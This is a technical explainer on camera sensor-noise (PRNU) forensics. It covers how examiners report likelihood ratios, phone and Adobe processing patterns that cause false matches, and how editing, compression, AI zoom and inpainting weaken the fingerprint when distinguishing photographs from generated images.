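Sensor noise depends on the light, but earlier work on generators had assumed that their noise is a fixed pattern laid over the picture. Klier and Baier tested for this difference by measuring the correlation between noise and brightness in each picture. The average was about −0.5 for both the phone photographs and the generated images, so darker areas tended to be noisier, with many exceptions in both groups. The developers of ChatGPT and Firefly need not have simulated a sensor to produce this pattern, and Klier and Baier suggest that the models may have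 learned it from photographs.

PRNU alone would give that figure the opposite sign, because PRNU grows with brightness. But a finished phone picture also contains other noise, and the phone's software brightens the shadows, which amplifies the noise in them. A trait that depends so much on processing would be weak evidence of a sensor even if generated images did not share it.

Periodic patterns in the pixels can't alone show whether a picture came from a camera or a generator, because they can appear in both. A generator's layers leave faint repeating patterns, but Klier and Baier analyzed the frequencies in the average noise of a Huawei P20 Pro and found weak periodic patterns similar to those others had published for diffusion models. The phone's own software is the likely cause.

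Most detectors of generated images don't look for traces of a camera sensor. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, describe one that passes a picture through a diffusion model and measures how much it changes, because generated images come back with smaller errors than photographs. A large error suggests only that the picture doesn't resemble the output of that kind of generator. Concluding that a camera took it would require ruling out every other kind.

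The survey also reports that, of nine detectors that work directly on pixels, the inventors tested three on images from a different family of generator than the one used in training, and only one on pictures with a different mix of scenes. The original papers don't show how the six that weren't tested on a different family would perform on a new type of generator, which is what anyone checking a picture in 2026 has to deal with.

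A generic noise test that finds noise unlike a camera's gives a reason to investigate. How strong a reason depends on how often phones with aggressive noise reduction produce the same result. Camera-like noise is weak evidence that the image is a photograph. Neither result supports a numerical estimate unless somebody has measured the test's error rates on recent generators and recent phones.

### How examiners word the result

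European laboratories report such evidence as a likelihood ratio, usually in words. NFI's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) presents this approach. The Dutch institute has used it throughout since 2010, and the network of nearly sixty European forensic laboratories has been working to adopt it.

Examiners at the Dutch institute report sensor fingerprint findings in a fixed form. They state how probable the findings are if a particular camera made the picture, compared with how probable they are if another camera did. They may limit the other cameras to a population, such as cameras of the same model, and the institute tests reference cameras of that model to see how well the method tells them apart. According to the leaflet, nobody can draw a representative sample of all the cameras in use, so the exact rarity of a pattern is unknown.

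The reported ratio compares the hypothesis that an image came from a particular camera with the hypothesis that it came from another camera. Neither hypothesis covers a generated image, so the ratio cannot be used to evaluate a defendant's claim that they never took the image and somebody generated it.

The words come from a scale, which NFI's *Vakbijlage Interdisciplinair Forensisch Onderzoek* (2026) sets out:

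| Likelihood ratio | The findings are ... under one hypothesis than the other |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | about equally probable |
| 2 to 10 | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | more probable |
| 100 to 10,000 | much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | very much more probable |
| over 1,000,000 | extremely more probable |

A match with a ratio of 41,000 is "very much more probable" if this phone took the picture than if another camera did. The same match, from an uncropped file, is "about equally probable" whether the phone took the picture or Firefly made it. Both statements can be true of one file, so a report that includes only the first would mislead a judge when the issue is whether the image was generated. The report also needs a second comparison with its own ratio, which requires measured error rates for generated images.

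American guidance is looser about the form of conclusions. SWGDE tells examiners to state the limits of the method and not to report numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation. In its worked example, police find two phones in a suspect's house. The analyst takes pictures with both, correlates their patterns with those of the questioned images, and gives the opinion that one of the phones took them. This is a direct statement about the source, with no stated alternative. For detecting computer-generated people, SWGDE relies on visible features such as hair, pores and places where skin touches skin, and it concedes that a single generated frame could in theory escape a human examiner.

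In an American court, the error rate is likely to come up. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) advises examiners to expect the question. It explains that under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, judges may consider whether others have tested a technique, whether it has a known error rate and whether experts generally accept it. For a sensor match, examiners usually cite the Flickr rate, which is relevant to a dispute about which camera took a photograph but not to one about whether a camera was involved at all. The cases that the document lists for image authentication all concern metadata, the descriptive data stored with a file, and none concerns a sensor fingerprint.

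Error rates look higher than the Flickr rate suggests when they are measured with likelihood ratios. CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a study of three ways to turn a match score into a ratio. The best one compares the questioned picture with cameras from the alternative population. It favoured the suspect's camera in 2.7% of cases where that camera had not taken the picture, and gave "strong" support in 87.7% of cases where it had. The 2.7% includes ratios only slightly above one, so it is not comparable with the rate of false matches at a threshold of 60, but it is the error rate a court would face if examiners reported ratios.

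A match also links a photograph only to a device, so showing who was holding the device requires separate evidence. The Dutch institute treats the connections between a suspect and an act as a chain, and when several links are uncertain, it reports that the chain is at least as strong as its weakest link. In its example, a fingerprint ties a man to a crowbar with a ratio of a million, and tool marks tie the crowbar to a forced door with a ratio of 1,000, so the combined ratio is at least 1,000.

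## Phone software that leaves the same pattern in many phones

The examiner's cleaning removes regular stripes from a fingerprint, but phone software can leave other traces that survive it. Phones of the same model run the same camera software, so these traces end up in all their fingerprints, and each phone's fingerprint begins to match pictures taken by the others. Even if every sensor is unique, the fingerprint the examiner has may not be.

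### How processing weakens one pattern and adds another

A phone's noise reduction works much like the examiner's denoising filter, but the phone saves the smoothed picture and throws away the residual, which contained most of the fingerprint.

When a phone merges frames, it aligns the scene from one frame to the next, which moves the sensor's pattern out of place. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, from the University of Vigo, reports such shifts in a merged Samsung picture. The pattern had moved 5 pixels along one axis and 3 along the other in the top left corner, but in the bottom left corner the 3-pixel shift went the opposite way. Because the shifts differ across the picture, an examiner cannot find one position where the sensor's whole fingerprint fits.

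Portrait mode blurs the background to imitate a large lens. Each blurred pixel is an average of its neighbours, and averaging 100 pixels reduces independent differences of 1% between pixels to about 0.1%. This removes most of the sensor's pattern and the random noise. The background would then look unnaturally smooth next to the sharp subject, so the software adds artificial noise. If it adds the same noise every time, photos from all the phones that use it will share a fingerprint.

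Nisar Bhat and Bianchi put this into a simple model in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification* (2022). They add one term, $S$, to the usual description of a picture:

$$I = I_0(1 + K) + \text{noise} + S$$

$K$ differs from sensor to sensor, while $S$ is the same for every phone of the model. Take the earlier example of a million pixels, with a sensor pattern of one grey level and other noise of five levels. Without a shared pattern, the right phone gets a PCE of about 38,000, and a wrong phone gets about 1. Now let the software add a shared pattern of one grey level. If the examiner compares a picture from one phone with the fingerprint of another, the expected correlation is

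$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1 + 25)(1 + 1)}} \approx 0.136$$

The wrong phone now scores about 18,500, and the right phone scores 74,000 because both its own pattern and the shared one match. But the score also depends on the picture's texture. In a busy picture with other noise of 20 levels, the right phone scores only about 5,000. A wrong phone with a smooth picture then scores higher than the right phone with a busy one, so no fixed threshold can separate right phones from wrong ones.

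The shared pattern causes a false match only if it is in both the fingerprint and the picture being tested. If it is in only one, it behaves like ordinary noise.

### The first warnings

In *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) repeated the Flickr test on newer devices. They downloaded more than 33,000 pictures from 45 phone models and 25 camera models, estimated a fingerprint for each user's device, and compared it with pictures that other people had taken with the same model. At the customary threshold of 60, the false positive rate was 18.1% for the Samsung Galaxy S10 at its 12-megapixel setting and 28.6% for the Huawei P20 Pro. Twelve of the thirteen iPhone models stayed below 1%, but the iPhone 11 Pro reached 8.5%. Some dedicated cameras also had high rates, including the Leica Q2 at 38% and the Fujifilm X-T30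 at 99.2%.

The 2009 test found 2.4 false matches in 100,000, but it compared pictures across many models, not just within one. For the Galaxy S10, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most 5.5 (one divided by the false match rate of 0.181). On the Dutch institute's scale, this means a match is "slightly more probable" if the phone in question took the picture than if another Galaxy S10 did.

Iuliani and colleagues checked whether the colliding accounts belonged to the same people. Location tags showed that the owners of the colliding iPhones had taken their pictures in distant places. Fujifilm writes the camera's serial number into the file, so for the X-T30 they could confirm that the cameras were different. Raising the threshold did not help, because wrong cameras often scored well above the median score for the right camera.

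For the iPhones, most false matches involved portrait mode. For the other brands, Iuliani and colleagues found no setting, firmware version or type of scene that explained them. They suspected pixel binning, in which a sensor combines groups of neighbouring pixels into one. The Huawei Mate 20 Pro had a false positive rate of 27.4% at 20 megapixels but no false positives at its full 40. However, the Huawei P30 Lite also bins its pixels and had almost no false matches.

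*Checking PRNU usability on modern devices* (Albisani, Iuliani and Piva, 2021) showed that the problem also occurs in the default mode, even when the examiner has evenly lit reference pictures, because they record the shared pattern as clearly as the sensor's own.

The problem affects only some of a phone's pictures. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi examined 4,643 of the Flickr pictures, from 67 users, and found that the false matches on Samsung phones came from a subset. On the Galaxy S10e, almost all pairs of affected pictures from different phones matched each other. On the lower-resolution Huawei settings, only 10% to 30% of such pairs did, perhaps because those phones add several different patterns. A classifier trained on how neighbouring pixels depend on each other recognised 98.8% of the affected pictures and flagged none of the clean ones. The classifier has to be trained on the exact phone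 model, so it helps most with phones that someone has already studied.

### Samsung, Apple and Adobe

Later work traced several of these collisions to particular software. The Vigo researchers estimated a fingerprint from one Galaxy S10 and compared it with pictures from other Samsung phones. It matched most pictures from the S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ sold outside the United States, but none from the American versions, which have a different chip. The estimate repeated along a diagonal, with peaks at multiples of 60 pixels in one direction and 65 in the other. The same pattern appeared in pictures from the phone's wide and telephoto cameras, which have separate sensors, so it must come from the processing, though its exact origin is still unclear.

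Samsung seems to have removed this pattern from its newer S models, apart from traces in some S21+ pictures. It remains in the mid-range A5 series, where the Galaxy A54, A55 and A56 (released in 2025) share one pattern after resizing. Most match scores in this series were above 10,000, whether or not the tested phone had taken the picture.

For the older S models, a good remedy is to take the reference pictures in raw format. Raw files skip the processing that adds the pattern, so the fingerprint contains only the sensor's part. With a raw fingerprint from an S10 and a threshold of 60, the Vigo researchers had no false positives and detected 94% of the phone's own ordinary pictures. Most of the pictures they missed were merged from several frames. The remedy requires having the phone, though, and the A5 series doesn't offer raw capture.

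The same group studied iPhones in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*. After blurring the background, Apple's software adds a fixed noise pattern whose strength depends on the local brightness and the camera's light sensitivity setting. The pattern itself depends mainly on the software version, and it was the same in every model the researchers tested from the iPhone 13 to the iPhone 15. In one comparison, two different iPhones scored 1.7 million on a measure similar to the PCE. The score fell to 4.6 when the researchers located the blurred areas and excluded them.

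Excluding those areas removed nearly all the false matches among the colliding iPhone 11 Pros. It worked less well on an iPhone 15 and an iPhone 12 mini, whose newer software doesn't add noise near edges. Those places are blurred, so they hold little of the sensor's pattern, but they lack the noise an examiner would use to identify and exclude them.

Finding Apple's pattern in a picture also suggests that the picture went through Apple's portrait processing, although the pattern can't show which iPhone was used. The researchers looked for it in 10,079 pictures and found it in 401 of the 402 iPhone portraits, with no false alarms. It survived sharing by WhatsApp. On the iPhone 15, owners can also apply the portrait effect to an ordinary photo afterwards, so the pattern may have been added after the photo was taken.

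The Leica's false matches came from a program on the photographers' computers. Butora and Bas (2024), in *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution*, reproduced the 2020 result and noticed that only five of seven sources of Leica Q2 pictures produced false matches. The pictures from all five had Adobe Lightroom or Photoshop tags deep in their metadata. Iuliani and colleagues had screened their files against a list of more than 90 editing programs but missed these pictures.

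Lightroom and Photoshop process raw pictures with 16 bits per colour value and usually save them with 8. Just before this conversion, they add a faint tile of 128 by 128 pixels, repeated across the picture. Adobe staff told Butora and Bas that this is dithering, which breaks up the visible bands that rounding can cause in a smooth sky. The tile can't simply be subtracted, because its form in the finished file changes with the brightness, the computer's processor and the JPEG settings. Butora and Bas therefore estimated it separately for each set of pictures, which removed the Leica's false matches. The Nikon D780 and Z50 showed no repeating tile, and their false matches remain unexplained.

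Adobe's pattern matters more to the question of machine generation than the phone makers' patterns do. Butora and Bas produced it without a camera, by exporting an image of constant colour. A generated image saved in 16 bits and exported the same way should pick it up too. If an examiner builds a fingerprint from a photographer's Lightroom exports without removing the pattern, the generated image could match that fingerprint, but the match would show only that the same program had processed the image and the photographs.

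### Subtracting what the other phones score

Removing shared patterns one by one means studying every phone maker's software, again after each update. Loison and colleagues tried a general correction instead. They compare the questioned picture with the suspected phone and with other phones of the same model and software version, and subtract:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{score for this phone} - \text{mean score for the other phones}$$

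The other phones' scores measure how much the shared pattern contributes to a given picture. Suppose the worked example has four phones. The right phone's corrected score is about 55,500 (74,000 − 18,500) for the smooth picture and about 3,700 for the busy one. A wrong phone gets about −18,500 and −1,200, because the average subtracted from its score includes the right phone's score. The two pictures' scores are still on very different scales, but any threshold between zero and 3,700 now works for both.

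To test this on current phones, Loison and colleagues selected 1,200 of 37,765 pictures, forty from each of 30 phones. The phones were ten iPhone 17 Pro Max, ten Galaxy S25 Ultra and ten Pixel 10 Pro or Pro XL. All the pictures used the phone's usual processing, without digital zoom. The researchers estimated each phone's fingerprint from half of its pictures and used the other half as the questioned pictures. They compared each questioned picture only with phones of the same model and software version, which is the hardest case.

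The table gives the share of a phone's own pictures that the test detected when the threshold allowed 5% false positives.

| Model and software version | Phones | Ordinary threshold for 5% false positives | Detected, ordinary score | Detected, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 213 | 32.5% | 77.5% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 1,527 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
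| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 314 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, build BYLR | 5 | 1,117 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, build CZF5 | 3 | 1,802 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra, build BZBB | 2 | 719 | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 2,652 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 2,051 | 52.5% | 77.5% |

With the ordinary score, keeping false positives to 5% required thresholds between 213 and 2,652, compared with the usual 60. Before the correction, iPhone images scored almost the same against the phone that took them as against other phones. After it, the scores were clearly separated, so the sensor's pattern must have been in those files, hidden under the shared one. The gain was smaller on the Samsung and Google phones. Some Pixel images matched their own phone exceptionally well, and Loison and colleagues could not explain why all of these were in landscape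 format.

For iOS 26.1, the correction raises the likelihood ratio of a match from about 2 to about 19, still far below the 41,000 of the Flickr test. A false positive rate of 5% is too high for a court, and the data are too few to measure stricter rates. Each group with two phones contains only 40 comparisons with the wrong phone, so 5% is two of them. The thresholds also come from the same phones as the results, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

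Loison and colleagues say the score is not ready for casework, mainly because it assumes the true phone is among the candidates. If it isn't, no phone pulls the average up, and the wrong phones score around zero instead of well below it. Some will then score above a low threshold, and the corrected thresholds on the iPhones ranged from 9 to 59. In real cases, the police often have one phone and need to know whether it or some unknown phone took the picture. The corrected score also changes whenever somebody adds or removes a phone. A fixed set of reference phones, all known not to be the suspect's, might solve this, but nobody has tested it. The set would need several phones for each model and software version, and the examiner would first have to establish which version made the picture.

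### A generative model inside the camera

The test left out night, portrait and zoomed pictures. Some phones now go beyond cleaning up what the sensor recorded when they zoom. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, Pro Res Zoom on the Pixel 10 Pro reaches 100x and uses the first diffusion model Google has run in its camera app. The Pixel 11 Pro extends this to 120x, again with generative AI. Bhutani (2026), in *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, found it surprisingly useful but with "glaring caveats". Simons (2026), in *Thinking of buying the base Pixel 11?*, lists the zoom first among the camera features that the cheaper phone lacks.

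Such a zoom needs a generator because the sensor records too few pixels. Suppose the phone has a lens that magnifies five times and a sensor with 48 million pixels. At 100x, the picture uses one twentieth of the sensor's width and height, which leaves 120,000 pixels. If the finished file has 12 million, the software has to supply a hundred pixels for every one the sensor measured. Ordinary enlargement would give a blur, so a diffusion model fills in what such a scene usually looks like. PhoneArena's *Pixel 10 Pro Res zoom* points to early sample pictures in which writing had turned into gibberish.

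In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025), Lynch and Hanna explain that the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG it takes, with a description that depends on the capture mode. An ordinary photo is labeled "computational capture", IPTC's term for merged captures. When Android Authority tried the phone, zoom pictures from 30x to 100x were labeled "Edited with AI tools". Erasing or moving an object in Google's editor produces the same label, so a viewer can't tell from it whether the owner altered the picture or only used high zoom.

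Of the five claims, *this sensor* and *some sensor* are true of a 100x picture, since light from the scene fell on the phone's chip. This is hard to prove from the pixels, because only a tiny part of the sensor recorded the scene and the diffusion model has redrawn what it recorded, so a missing match would mean very little. *Unchanged* is true if nobody alters the file afterwards, even though the file is labelled "edited". *No generative step* is false. *Real scene* is true in outline but unreliable in detail, which matters a great deal if the picture is evidence of the wording of a sign or who was standing at a window.

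Pixel phones also have a feature called Add Me, which combines two shots so that the person holding the phone can appear in the group picture. Android Authority found that the combined picture gets the same label as a crop or a change of brightness, because everything in it came from the camera. A group picture of people who never stood together therefore lacks the AI label that a picture of a real bird with invented feathers gets.

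## What editing, enhancement and recompression do to the pattern

A phone's software has already weakened the sensor's pattern by the time it saves a picture. Afterwards the owner may edit the file, an app may enhance it, and a website usually shrinks and compresses it again. A cryptographic signature over the pixels stops verifying if any pixel changes, whereas the sensor's pattern fades gradually. The premise that the pattern survives ordinary processing therefore holds only for some edits.

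An edit can prevent a match by destroying the pattern, as smoothing does, or by moving it, as rotation does. A pattern that has only moved is still in the file even though the match score drops sharply, so an examiner who works out how it moved can reverse the change.

### Weakening the pattern and moving it

The worked example had a million pixels, a sensor pattern of one grey level, other noise of five levels and an expected PCE of 38,000. Now suppose a website shrinks the picture to 100,000 pixels. Each new pixel is an average of about ten old ones, which cuts the pattern to about 0.32 grey levels. Suppose that recompression then removes two thirds of what is left, so that the pattern is ten times weaker than at the start, while leftover scene detail and compression errors keep the other noise at five levels. The expected correlation is

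$$\rho = \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.02$$

and the expected PCE is 0.02² × 100,000, or about 40. By the customary threshold of 60, the picture no longer matches the camera that took it.

The pattern has not vanished. At a single known position, random noise would reach a score of 40 less than once in a billion attempts. But the examiner seldom knows how much a picture was cropped or shrunk. If she had to try 100 million independent combinations of size and shift, about one unrelated picture in forty would reach 40 by chance. She could justify a lower threshold only by putting pictures of known origin through the same steps and counting the false matches. Geradts asks for similar testing before anyone applies the thresholds from his simulations to casework.

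Edits that move the pattern lower the score more than edits that weaken it, but they destroy less of the evidence. If the owner rotates a picture by half a degree to straighten the horizon, only a central square about 115 pixels a side stays within half a pixel of its old position. That square is 1.3% of the picture, and the expected PCE is about 7. If the examiner rotates the picture back by the correct angle, most of the original score returns.

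| What happened to the million-pixel picture | Expected PCE |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38,000 |
| Cropped to 100,000 pixels, right position found | 3,800 |
| Pattern ten times weaker, all pixels kept | 400 |
| Shrunk to 100,000 pixels, pattern ten times weaker | 40 |
| Tilted by half a degree, no correction | 7 |
| Tilted by half a degree, then turned back | nearly 38,000 |

Rotating an image by a quarter turn does not damage the pattern, because it moves pixels without blending them. Loison and colleagues tried both possible orientations of each image and kept the higher score.

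Martín-Rodríguez, Isasi-de-Vicente and Fernández-Barciela (2023), in *A Stress Test for Robustness of Photo Response Nonuniformity*, measured how much such changes reduce the method's accuracy. They used 2,057 pictures from six phones, none newer than 2016. For each picture, they took the central 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and picked the phone whose fingerprint matched best. They picked the wrong phone for 9% of the unaltered pictures, whereas guessing would be wrong 83% of the time.

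They then ran every test with two sets of fingerprints, one from untouched pictures and one from pictures that had gone through the same change as the test pictures. If a change only moves the pattern, fingerprints moved in the same way should match again.

| Change to the questioned pictures | Wrong phone, untouched references | Wrong phone, references changed the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged threefold and shrunk back | 9% | 9% |
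| Rotated and turned back with an error of half a degree | 78% | 10% |
| Noise reduction with a standard Wiener filter | 33% | 23% |
| Noise reduction with a wavelet filter | 11% | 13% |
| Added noise combined with small distortions | 82% | 47% |

The small tilt made the method nearly useless, but almost all the evidence survived, since the error fell back to 10% with tilted references. The Wiener filter did less harm at first, but most of it was permanent. The combination in the last row did both kinds of damage. Martín-Rodríguez and colleagues designed these changes to defeat the test without spoiling the picture, but someone straightening a horizon can do much the same by accident.

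An examiner who has the camera and knows which app the owner used can run her reference pictures through the same app.

Phones complicate the search for the right size because they make smaller files in several ways. *Source Camera Attribution of Multi-Format Devices* (Taspinar, Mohanty and Memon, 2019) lists combining neighbouring pixels, skipping lines, cropping and ordinary scaling. A video still and a shrunken photo from the same phone may have the same dimensions but come from different selections of sensor pixels. The paper defines a "ratio of alignment", which measures how many sensor pixels the corresponding pixels of two files share. When the ratio is low, shifting the finished pictures cannot fully align them, so the examiner has to work out how the phone reduced each file.

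### Compression, uploads and noise reduction

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 components, from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. It rounds the amount of each component to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for finer detail. Suppose that noise in a smooth area typically shifts each amount by about five grey levels. With a step of 10, roughly a third of the amounts round to something other than zero. With a step of 60, practically none do, so the sensor's pattern disappears with the rest of the noise in the areas where it is otherwise easiest to detect.

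Kotegar (2021), in *Beyond PRNU*, tried to avoid the problem by using a neural network to find a device's traces in coarser detail, and reports that these traces withstand rotation and aggressive JPEG compression. It is less clear that they come from the sensor. Bruno, Cattaneo and Capasso (2020), in *On the Reliability of the PNU for Source Camera Identification Tasks*, attribute the coarse part of a camera's noise to things such as dust, optical surfaces and zoom settings, and do not consider it a sensor characteristic. Such a trace might distinguish the devices in an experiment but change when somebody cleans the lens.

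Compression by neural network may damage the pattern more than ordinary JPEG does. In JPEG AI, a newer standard, a network rebuilds the picture from a compact description that has little room for noise. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) found that JPEG AI misleads detectors of deepfakes and spliced pictures more than ordinary JPEG does, and that the effect grows with the amount of compression. The experiments did not include sensor fingerprints.

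Uploading does not always remove the pattern. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) tested 13 social networks and found that the sensor's pattern withstood the compression of all of them. None of the conventional watermarking methods in the same study did. The size of the surviving copy probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the Dutch institute's warning about social media and with the steep losses that Croitoru and colleagues measured when they shrank pictures. In the worked example, a copy with a million pixels still scores 400 after a tenfold weakening, and a preview with 100,000 pixels scores 40. Platforms also change their settings, so a result from 2020 is weak evidence about a particular upload in 2026.

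One pass of noise reduction often leaves some of the pattern behind, because the filter cannot tell all of the noise from fine scene detail. Bruno and colleagues photographed a test sheet with 20 Nikon cameras of the same model, ran a wavelet filter over the pictures, and could still find traces of the original camera. They used a tripod, controlled light and a sheet designed to bring out noise, which made the pattern easier to detect, but a similar filter raised the error rate in the stress test by only about two percentage points.

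Editing can also add traces. Butora and Bas found a repeating tile in Lightroom and Photoshop exports, which may raise the score of a picture whose sensor pattern is nearly gone.

### A matcher trained on edited pictures

The PCE requires the fingerprint and the picture to line up. *CAMPrints* (Sun, Chan and Han, 2025) presents a system that tries to recognise the camera even when they don't, so that photographers can find stolen and altered copies of their work. One neural network extracts the noise, and another turns it into a short list of numbers that should be similar for any two pictures from the same sensor. The training included only four kinds of alteration: colour changes, geometric distortion, added noise, and cropping followed by resizing.

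CAMPrints had an average AUC of 0.92 in a test on more than 4,000 pictures from 36 phones of eight models, with ten single edits and 30 combinations. AUC is the probability that a matching pair of pictures scores higher than a non-matching pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three systems that use the PCE did about as well when an edit changed only the pixels' values, such as their colours. When an edit moved the pixels, those systems were close to guessing, at about 0.56, while CAMPrints stayed at 0.92. A thorough search over sizes and angles would probably narrow that gap for simple crops and rotations, though not for distortions that move each part of the picture differently.

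The AUC fell slowly, from 0.93 to 0.87, as more edits were applied. It was 0.93 after automatic adjustment in Photoshop and 0.88 after automatic adjustment in Android's Gallery, which may also crop and rotate the image. Sun and colleagues also took screenshots of 50 pictures, uploaded them and downloaded them again. The AUC was 0.89 for Facebook and Tumblr and 0.85 for Instagram. They attribute Instagram's lower score to its compression, which they say removes more fine detail.

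A method with a high AUC can still give weak evidence in an individual case. When CAMPrints accepted 20% of the non-matching pictures, it recognised 87% of the matching ones, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. On the Dutch scale, that makes the finding "slightly more probable" if the camera took the picture. To recognise more than 95% of matching pictures, it had to accept about half of the others. Those rates are good enough for finding stolen pictures, because a photographer can check the few false hits that remain. In a search of 210,000 images, CAMPrints cut the false hits for each stolen picture from 20.2 to 3.9.

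It is also unclear how much of this performance comes from the sensor. The non-matching pictures came from other devices, but with only four or five phones of each model, most randomly chosen pairs would involve two different models. A network can learn to tell models apart by their processing, and *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), a survey, notes that traces of the model are much stronger than those of the individual device. Testing only phones of the same model would resolve this. However, CAMPrints did nearly as well, at 0.91, on 200 Flickr pictures from 25 devices absent from its training data, including the iPhone 15 Pro Max.

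Sun and colleagues exclude severe shrinking and any edit in which a diffusion model regenerates the picture, so their results don't cover the AI enhancement that many apps now offer.

### AI enhancement

A neural network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones learns to treat the sensor's pattern as an error to correct. AI upscaling goes further because it has to generate new fine detail, which is where the pattern was. Masud and colleagues attribute the invented content in zoomed and night pictures to training that rewards a convincing look. The resulting image can look sharper than the original while retaining less of the sensor's pattern.

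Measurements of how well a fingerprint survives a current enhancement app are hard to find. The closest ones concern software that develops raw sensor data into pictures. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) tested cases where one program develops the reference pictures and another develops the questioned one. On patches of 128 or 256 pixels a side, the true positive rate fell by 17 percentage points at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Large patches were less affected, and neural networks weakened the match more than conventional software did.

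*Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) used the sensor's pattern to find altered regions in pictures developed by several programs, including neural ones. Accuracy scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, where 1 means the test marked exactly the altered pixels. The conditions were favorable, with the same pictures used at every stage and no compression. Enhancing a finished JPEG should damage the pattern more than either experiment did, because the file has already lost some of it.

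### Generative fill

Inpainting tools, which fill a gap with generated content, often change every pixel outside the gap too, because they pass the whole picture through an autoencoder. An encoder network reduces the picture to a compact description, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from it. The description can hold the scene but very little random-looking noise. Nebioglu and colleagues explain the loss mathematically: a decoder that minimises the average squared error produces the average of all the pictures that fit the description, so any noise the description doesn't record averages out. They acknowledge that real decoders also have other training goals, but they measured the loss of fine detail in several models.

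One test used 30,000 sets of three pictures: an original, a copy with an inpainted region, and that copy with the original pixels put back outside the region. The median edit covered about 4% of the picture. The autoencoder alone accounted for 97% of the change in fine detail outside the edited region. In a direct check for sensor noise, inpainting had destroyed the match with the camera's pattern. Putting the original pixels back restored the match exactly outside the edit, because those pixels are identical to the original's.

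The researchers also passed untouched photographs through the autoencoder, without generating anything, to find out what detectors of generated images react to. The table gives the results for one detector that uses only the pixels. Its middle column follows from their separate check of sensor noise.

| Picture | Sensor's pattern | Share that the detector called generated |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | Intact | 1% |
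| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, nothing generated | Destroyed | 91% |
| Photograph with an inpainted region | Destroyed everywhere | 89% |
| The same, with original pixels put back | Intact outside the region | 11% |

A genuine photograph that has been through an autoencoder therefore fails both tests, and a partly generated picture can pass both. An examiner who relied on two independent methods would get the same wrong answer from both. This can happen without any effort to deceive, because Photoshop's Generative Fill and options in two popular open-source tools already keep the original background. The detector's accuracy on their output was 57% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

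Newer tools may do less damage. The autoencoder in FLUX.1 changed the background by about a third less than the older one in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and RePaint, which works directly on pixels, left it unchanged. Nebioglu and colleagues did not report whether a sensor fingerprint survives the FLUX.1 autoencoder. Adding realistic noise afterwards doesn't restore the fingerprint. In their test, generic noise resembled a camera's statistically but didn't contain any particular camera's pattern. Copying in a known camera's pattern is a different operation and a deliberate forgery.

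A match for the whole picture is weak evidence about any one part of it. If generated content with similar noise replaces 4% of the original pixels in the million-pixel example, the expected PCE falls only from 38,000 to about 35,000. If it replaces 90%, the expected PCE is still about 380, more than six times the threshold. A match therefore shows only that the sensor recorded some of the picture, and the examiner has to test the parts separately to find out which parts it recorded.

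### Testing region by region

The block-by-block test of Chen and colleagues also works with a small window that slides across the picture, as in *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013). An examiner who has pictures from unknown cameras can first group them by their noise and estimate a fingerprint for each group.

It is hard for the examiner to show that the pattern is missing, because a weak correlation in a small window may mean either that the pattern is absent or that the window has too few pixels to reveal it. For the worked example, the next table gives the expected correlation in an unaltered square as a multiple of what chance alone would typically produce. A generated square should come out between about −1 and 1.

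| Side of the square | Smooth and bright | Busy texture | Pattern ten times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 50 | 13 | 5.1 |
| 128 pixels | 25 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 64 pixels | 13 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 32 pixels | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A square 32 pixels on a side is easy to judge in the smooth, bright picture, but once the pattern is weakened tenfold, even a square 128 pixels on a side is hard to judge. If the examiner sets her limit halfway, at 1.3, she misjudges about 10% of both unaltered and generated squares. A million-pixel picture contains about 61 of these larger squares, so around six would look altered in a picture that nobody had touched. Using still larger squares is more reliable, but a small edit then fills only part of a square and lowers its score less.

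*Fusion of Camera Model and Source Device Specific Forensic Methods* (2020) reports that fingerprint tests do poorly on small altered regions, especially in textured areas. Neural networks that look for traces of the camera model handled regions as small as 64 by 64 pixels but failed under strong compression. The paper combines the two methods because they have different weaknesses.

A missing pattern in one region also has innocent explanations. The region may be overexposed or nearly black, the owner may have retouched a blemish with an ordinary brush, or the phone may have blurred the background in portrait mode. A predictor such as the one Chen and colleagues built can allow for brightness and texture, but it can't account for blur that somebody applied later.

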